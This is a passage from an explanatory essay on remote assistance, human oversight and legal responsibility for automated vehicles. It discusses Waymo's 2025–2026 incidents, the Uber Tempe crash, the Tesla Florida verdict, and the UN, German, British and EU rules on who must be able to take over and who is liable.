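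They also infer that the cars rely on remote staff in dangerous situations, because many of the cars pull over if they lose contact with the office. The cars do need staff to finish some trips, but the software chooses and carries out the stop by itself, so losing contact need not cause a crash. Aurora has made it a design rule that a lorry's safety should not suffer if nobody answers its request, for whatever reason.

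### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus on the other side of the road had stopped for children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

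Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane beside it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause. Nobody has yet explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American licence or was looking at an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff abroad cannot be the reason.

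The car had stopped correctly, and the agent's answer set it moving again. In the backup formula, this was a harmful human intervention when the automation was right.

The car's ability to reject bad advice didn't help. As the companies describe it, that ability mainly protects against suggested paths that would cause a collision, and the lane past the bus was clear. The danger was that children might step into the road. The software had requested help interpreting the scene, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

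Designers could have the software combine an agent's answer with its own evidence. Suppose the software puts the chance that a bus is loading at 90 per cent in each of 1,000 scenes, and agents asked whether it is loading answer wrongly 2 per cent of the time. In the 900 scenes where the bus is loading, agents wrongly answer "No" 18 times. In the other 100, they correctly answer "No" 98 times. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16 per cent, would send the car past a loading bus. That is far too many, even though the agents are very reliable, so the car should stay where it is and ask again.

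Waymo's software has also made this mistake by itself. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the following November NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations it was looking at had happened afterwards.

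### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, the streets jammed, and police had to direct traffic. The city's emergency department advised people to stay at home.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. During early deployment, it also had them check with remote staff in some of these cases as a precaution. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that this worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

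That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. So many cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some had to wait for answers in streets that were already full. Waymo says the delays added to the congestion, but it does not say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited.

Waymo then paused its service in the area. It directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

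A backlog of requests can grow quickly. Suppose ten agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can clear 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes.

| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 20 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Few or none | Short |
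| 25 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 40 | 400 | 20 minutes |

These agents can handle 20 requests a minute, so they have spare capacity on a normal day, when 15 come in. But a surge to 25, only a quarter above capacity, leaves cars standing at junctions for minutes. If requests fall back to 15 a minute once 100 cars are waiting, the agents need another 20 minutes to clear the queue. Meanwhile, each waiting car may block the traffic behind it, and the resulting jam can trigger requests from other driverless cars.

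In a power cut, the cars all need help at once, which overloads a remote office staffed for an average day.

More staff would help up to a point. In the example, three extra agents would be enough for 25 requests a minute, but a surge to 40 would require twice the original number of agents, half of whom would have little to do on most days. Waymo can move work from one centre to another, which helps if a building loses its connection but not if staff at every centre are busy. Zoox monitors its staff's workload and can take taxis out of service when it gets too high. This keeps the queue short but leaves passengers without a ride.

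Checking the agents' advice more carefully would lengthen the queue. Requiring two agents to agree on every answer might have kept the car in Austin from passing the bus, but the ten agents would then clear only ten requests a minute.

Waymo chose to have its cars ask remote staff for approval less often. It gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". At these junctions, the update moved the cars up from Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a machine acts only if a person approves, towards acting without approval.

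That choice is sound if the confirmations had become a formality. The best evidence would be the share of requests in which an agent told the car not to go, which Waymo has not published. The update removed a real safeguard if agents held back one car in 50, but made very little difference if they almost never did so.

### Closed freeway lanes

The cars in the blackout sent requests to remote staff too often. The problem on freeways in 2026 was that cars drove into places where they should not have been.

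On 11 and 19 April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the roadworks or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

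Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 of them. New software was better at recognising roadworks and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and was still doing so in late July, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

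The problem recurred in the autumn, with Waymo counting eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three apparently involved the cars that entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

A day later, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind police cars that were holding back traffic, a maneuver called a traffic break. The Waymo tried to pass them and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked its way.

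California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesman told KQED that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active roadworks (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order covers testing as well as paid trips, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

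Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It had been using them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, each of which seems to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Rivers reported at the end of the month that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The cars are staying off freeways until it has one. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed-lane incidents.

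Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can safely detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

Remote assistance is poorly suited to these failures. If a car's software has not recognised that a lane is closed, nothing prompts it to request help. Even if it does, a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 145 metres while it waits five seconds for an answer. It therefore has to recognise enough of the danger to slow down before a person can help much. The June remedy combined better recognition, lower speed and more remote help. Eleven incidents still occurred in less than six weeks that autumn, though there might have been more without the remedy.

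Few of the people who controlled the cars in this episode were answering requests. Police officers stopped one car by getting in its way. Waymo's safety committee and the DMV stopped the rest by ordering them off the freeway. Such an order doesn't require quick reactions or a view of the road, and it applies to thousands of cars at once. It also comes late, since Waymo had received many warnings before California acted.

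### Police officers and other emergency scenes

Waymo's other November recall involves almost exactly the same situation as the police officer at the crossroads. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

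The car followed the officer's gestures at first, which shows progress, since Cummings in 2014 called such gestures extremely difficult for a driverless car to follow. But the incident also shows a fault, because a competent human driver still knows an officer is there when a passing van blocks the view.

The past year's incidents suggest that dealing with emergency vehicles, which Shneiderman left entirely to the human driver, is a hard task. Police cars, traffic officers, roadworks and school buses loading passengers all replace the usual rules of the road with temporary ones, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with each.

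The incidents give less support to his remedy. Five of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin were ordinary passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people, and full human control didn't make those drivers obey the signals. The Waymo was the only vehicle that the NTSB describes as stopping at all.

Remote staff also cannot supply what Shneiderman asks for. In most fleets they cannot steer or brake, they usually join in only when the software sends a request, and the software may not follow their advice. An agent who sees an officer waving can usefully tell the car what the gesture means, but this is far less than full control. Waymo came closer to the regional centres Shneiderman proposes when it ordered its cars to park during the blackout than it does when its agents answer individual cars.

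### More help or fewer questions

One reading of this record is that driverless cars still need people. All seven companies employ remote staff, although some insist that their software can drive safely without help. When Waymo's cars drove into roadworks in the spring, the company improved the software and also gave its staff more ways to help. A person may immediately understand a strange scene that the software cannot.

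Judging by Motional's figures, the remaining work may get harder. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions were about getting round unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6 per cent, because the cars had learned to avoid more of them on their own. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, Motional's agents may need better training as the automation improves, since fewer of their cases will be routine.

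The opposite reading is that the cars must depend less on people. Remote staff are too slow to help a car at freeway speed, can set a correctly stopped car moving with a single wrong answer, and may be unavailable when hundreds of cars need an answer. Waymo's fleet grew from just over 3,000 vehicles in February to 4,488 in November, so the company would need nearly 50 per cent more remote staff if the request rate stayed constant. Waymo says that its request rate per mile has fallen considerably, and expects it to keep falling.

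Both readings can be right about different moments. While a car is moving, its software has to keep it from hitting anything and detect when it can't handle a scene. Once the car has stopped safely, a person has time to explain the scene. Aurora's rule that a lorry must stay safe when nobody answers is a good test of this division, but the rule should also cover people waiting for an ambulance blocked by a stopped car.

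Regulators would learn more from how often cars request remote help, which the companies withhold, although a falling rate can mislead. The rate may fall because the software interprets more scenes correctly, or because engineers have changed it to send fewer requests, as Waymo did after the blackout. A car that drives into a closed lane without recognising it sends no request, so the rate does not reflect that error.

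## Who is responsible when control is divided

Nobody was hurt when a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo that it could pass a school bus in Austin, so no court has had to decide who was to blame. If the car had hit a child, lawyers could have tried to blame the agent, the agent's employer, Waymo, or the engineers who let a single answer set the car moving. The arguments for human control so far have mostly been about safety. A further, partly moral argument is that a person should stay in control so that somebody answers for what the machine does.

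Shneiderman writes in Issues in Science and Technology that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do "because they, not the machines, are responsible." A machine cannot apologise, pay damages or serve a sentence, so blaming it leaves a victim's family with nobody to hold to account.

Under that principle, the machine can't be responsible, but the driver isn't necessarily responsible either, because engineers and managers are people too. And if people are responsible because they can anticipate what the automation will do, they have a good excuse when the designers left them unable to anticipate it.

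*Human-controllable AI* argues that accountability breaks down if people give up control completely. This is plausible for punishment, since it is unfair to punish someone who could not have acted differently. It is much less plausible for compensation, because an insurer can pay an injured cyclist whether or not anybody was controlling the car.

### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes blame an accident on someone who had limited control over the automated system involved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person's role to that of the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to spare the people inside some of the force. But while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, a network of ethnographers who work in industry. Designers may create one without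 meaning to.

According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, Madeleine Clare Elish drew on the history of aircraft autopilots, where attention stayed on the pilot's responsibility even as automation took over more of the flying. A passage of hers in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains one way this happens. Certification covers the autopilot but not its interaction with the pilot. If an accident arises from that interaction, and the autopilot did not malfunction under the terms of its certification, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

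Another, more practical reason is that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), though often not the most culpable.

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, apply similar reasoning to Level 2 cars. They imagine a two-person team in which only one member has the instructions. The other must finish the job without notice if the first cannot, and takes all the blame if the team fails. They argue that accidents in such a team are foreseeable because researchers have known for decades that people monitor automation badly. Foreseeability matters in court because a designer may be liable for omitting a precaution if science had already linked its absence to that kind of accident.

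Experiments suggest that the public may blame machines too little. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people read about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one, but when both did, they blamed the machine less.

An operator who is blamed may still deserve it. One test is whether the operator had what a working override requires: the information, time, skill and authority to prevent the crash, and a control that worked. An operator who had all of these has a weak case that the blame is unfair.

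### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat and take over if necessary.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system did.

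| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer round it |
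| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent and held back its braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors worked, but each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

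Uber delayed emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. During that second the software checked the danger, or the operator could take over, but the car didn't alert the operator that the delay had begun. If the crash was unavoidable after the delay, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the impact. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 17 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving.

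Vasquez was meant to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

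The operator probably could have prevented Herzberg's death. The car was about 110 metres from Herzberg when its radar first detected her. A driver who reacted in 2.72 seconds, the mean in the takeover studies, and then braked hard would have stopped in about 82 metres. This assumes the driver could have seen Herzberg from that distance, but the NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

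The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, however, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors treated the company and the operator differently. Polk (2019), the attorney for a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

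Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

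*Unsafe at any AUC* treats Vasquez as a moral crumple zone. The description only partly fits, because she had a working brake, the authority to use it and probably enough time. But her job was to watch a system that usually needed no intervention, and people are bad at doing that for long periods. Uber designed the job, removed the backup braking and supervised her poorly. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for looking away, but she was the only one convicted, which gives Elish's argument considerable support.

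### The Tesla verdict in Florida

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, along a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up.

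The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or give McGee an audible warning.

McGee accepted that watching the road was his job, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and start using Autopilot again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. According to its manual, automated steering was only for highways and other limited-access roads,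 but the car let him use it on the road where he crashed.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial because McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the two were also awarded $200 million in punitive damages to divide, CBT News reports. McGee had already settled with both. Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Carrier Management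 (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

Business groups defend the company in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs said the car should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. It adds that automatic braking for obstacles beside the road could make cars stop suddenly for dangers that don't exist, and that punishing a company for adding one safety feature but not three more will discourage it from adding any.

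The Chamber's strongest argument is about what caused the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that confining Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and one of them, Missy Cummings, accepted that he might have reached for his phone in any car. The argument about industry custom is weaker, because Cadillac had been selling a system with a driver-facing camera, limited to mapped motorways, since 2017. The 23 lockouts matter most, because they showed Tesla that this driver was not doing the job its design depended on.

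The verdict shows that a court can hold a driver mainly responsible without excusing the company, but it may not help many drivers. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, whereas most people killed in Autopilot crashes were driving. In most US states, a driver who is 67 per cent at fault would recover nothing, as Marquette Law School points out.

The courts considered both crashes after someone had died. Legislators can decide in advance who must act and who will be held responsible if they don't.

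### The rule that every car needs a driver

For decades, road law was close to the strict view of human control. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which sets common traffic rules for most of Europe and many other countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control" it.

An amendment that took effect in July 2022 added Article 34 bis. Under this article, a car meets the requirement for a driver while an automated driving system is in use, if the system complies with the technical rules and with the law of the country where the car is being driven. Each country can therefore decide whether to require a human driver.

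The UN's vehicle rules have become stricter about attention when the driver is still driving. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems and requires the car to prompt a driver who has looked away from the road for five seconds. By contrast, the Tesla driver who died in Florida in 2016 could go nearly six minutes without the car detecting his hands.

### UN Regulation 157 and the ten-second wait

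UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally capped their speed at 60 kilometres per hour but has allowed up to 130 since January 2023.

The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car must also check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it cannot confirm this from the previous 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand".

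A takeover then goes as follows:

1. The car issues the request and keeps driving.
2. Within four seconds it must make the request more urgent, for example by vibrating the seat.
3. If the driver has still not taken over, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.
4. It slows with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

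At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop when braking at that rate, more than half a kilometre in total. At 60 kilometres per hour, the total is about 200 metres. Ten seconds is adequate for a distracted driver, according to one of the reviews of takeover times. But the driver is not guaranteed ten seconds, because the car may start braking to a stop immediately after a severe failure.

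The regulation requires the car to record when the system was on, when it issued a takeover request and when the driver took over. Without that record, a driver and a manufacturer could each blame the other for a crash, though the regulation does not settle who pays for it.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act treats a person who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver even while the car drives itself. The driver may turn away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over "without delay" when the car signals them to, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. The act does not define "without delay" in seconds.

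For driverless cars, a 2021 amendment created a role called the technical supervisor. The supervisor must be a human being but can work from an office and does not have to watch the car continuously. The supervisor must be able to switch off the automated driving at any time, and the car must then reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

The supervisor's other main power is to approve manoeuvres. Suppose a German driverless car is waiting at a red light and cannot interpret a police officer's gesture. It stays safely stopped, proposes driving on, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. If the supervisor approves, the car drives on unless its own checks show that this would endanger somebody. The car is at Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for that one decision, but otherwise drives without needing approval.

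The car must signal early enough for the supervisor to respond, but the supervisor's reaction time matters less than a driver's because the car has to be safe while it waits.

Compensation comes first from the car's keeper, usually its owner or the company that runs it. The keeper is liable even when not at fault, and for automated driving the law doubles the usual limit for deaths and injuries to 10 million euros. A Level 3 driver is also liable unless they show that they were not at fault. A technical supervisor is not presumed to be at fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor too. A manufacturer may be liable for a defective product.

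This protects supervisors from ruinous claims, but a supervisor who carelessly approves a fatal manoeuvre could still be prosecuted under the general criminal law. Anyone who spends all day approving proposals based on a camera picture could become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in separating the person in the driver's seat from responsibility for the driving. A car counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised it and it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so that they can step in immediately. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

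A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must keep each authorised car up to that standard. Regulators can fine the company, order it to put matters right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and the individual it nominates to answer for that information can also be guilty.

Some cars will need a person who can take over, whom the act calls the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person commits no offence because of how it drives. If it jumps a red light, the company is responsible. The user-in-charge still has duties unrelated to driving, such as making sure the car is insured.

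A takeover request starts a transition period, which must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. Under the act, each car's authorisation sets the length of this period. Throughout it, the car must keep driving safely and legally, and it must be able to deal safely with a person who never responds. Once the period ends, the user-in-charge loses the immunity and can be prosecuted as a driver.

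This answers much of Elish's objection, because people are not legally responsible for what happened before they had a fair chance to act. How fair that chance is depends on how long the period lasts. If regulators allowed only a few seconds because an average driver needs 2.72 seconds, many slower drivers would become legally responsible for a car they did not yet control.

Other cars will have no user-in-charge. A licensed operator has to oversee each of their trips and deal with problems such as a breakdown, but nobody needs to be able to drive the car remotely.

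Under a 2018 act, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the people it injures first, so they do not have to work out whose fault it was. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was responsible. The 2024 act also restricts the words that companies may use to market cars that are not authorised as self-driving, which is relevant to the complaint about the name "Autopilot" in the Florida case.

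### The UN's general rules for automated driving

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of system on one kind of road. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft that covers automated driving systems in general, with or without a person as fallback. It sent the draft forward for a vote in June.

The draft puts most of the burden on the manufacturer, which must show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer needs a process for managing safety, which auditors check, and a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe. Testers then try the car on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must monitor it in use and report problems.

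If the design relies on a person taking over, the draft requires the manufacturer to show that the takeover works. If the design doesn't rely on a takeover, the draft does not require a person who can drive. This resembles the US approval of Zoox's cars, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Like Regulation 157, the draft leaves compensation to national law.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a general rule on human oversight in Article 14. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, and the companies that supply them must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

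- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is going wrong;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automation;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list covers much of what a working override needs, including information and authority, but it sets no time limit. Its warning about over-reliance might have helped Bainbridge's operators and McGee. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so the article does not always require a person to approve each action.

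Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. Article 2 of the act exempts AI safety components from most of the act's requirements if they belong to products covered by certain existing laws, including the EU's rules for approving motor vehicles. But when the European Commission writes new vehicle rules about such AI, it must take Article 14 and the neighbouring requirements into account. Oversight of an automated car in Europe therefore depends on vehicle regulations and national traffic law.

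EU law on compensation applies directly to cars. A new product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software without the victim having to prove negligence. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date.

### Who must be able to step in

| Rule | Who must be able to act | How fast | Who answers |
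|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Driver | Immediately | National law decides, usually the driver first |
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Driver | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop | National law decides |
| Germany, Level 3 | Driver | Without delay | Keeper and driver; manufacturer for defects |
| Germany, driverless | Technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre or stop the car | Promptly, while the car waits safely | Keeper; supervisor if careless; manufacturer for defects |
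| Britain, user-in-charge | Person in the driver's seat | By the end of a period set for each car | Company for the driving until then; insurer pays victims first |
| Britain, no user-in-charge | Licensed operator, who need not be able to drive the car | No fixed time | Company and operator; insurer pays victims first |
| UN general draft | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | National law decides |

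Only the Level 2 rules depend on a human who can intervene at any moment. The Level 3 rules require a person who can take over, but also a car that can cope if that person does nothing, so they don't rely on the driver for safety the way Uber relied on Vasquez to avoid hitting Herzberg. Germany requires a person who can stop a driverless car or approve its next move. Britain's rules for cars with no user-in-charge, and the UN draft's rules for designs with no human fallback, require a competent system and a company that is responsible for it.

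These last rules weaken the moral case for keeping a driver. A company can pay damages, lose its licence and, as the Florida jury showed, be punished. The company, not the person in the seat, also chose the sensors, software and warnings. Somebody at the company can satisfy the tracing condition of meaningful human control better than a passenger who has been told to pay attention.

Making the company answerable also has drawbacks. A fine is easier to bear than a conviction, and a large company may treat it as an expense. Company liability also depends on a regulator that can obtain the company's data and is willing to stop its cars, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles was in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. If the regulator is weak, removing the driver's liability could leave nobody answerable in practice. Requiring a driver again would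 give prosecutors someone to charge, but an inattentive driver would not make the car safer.
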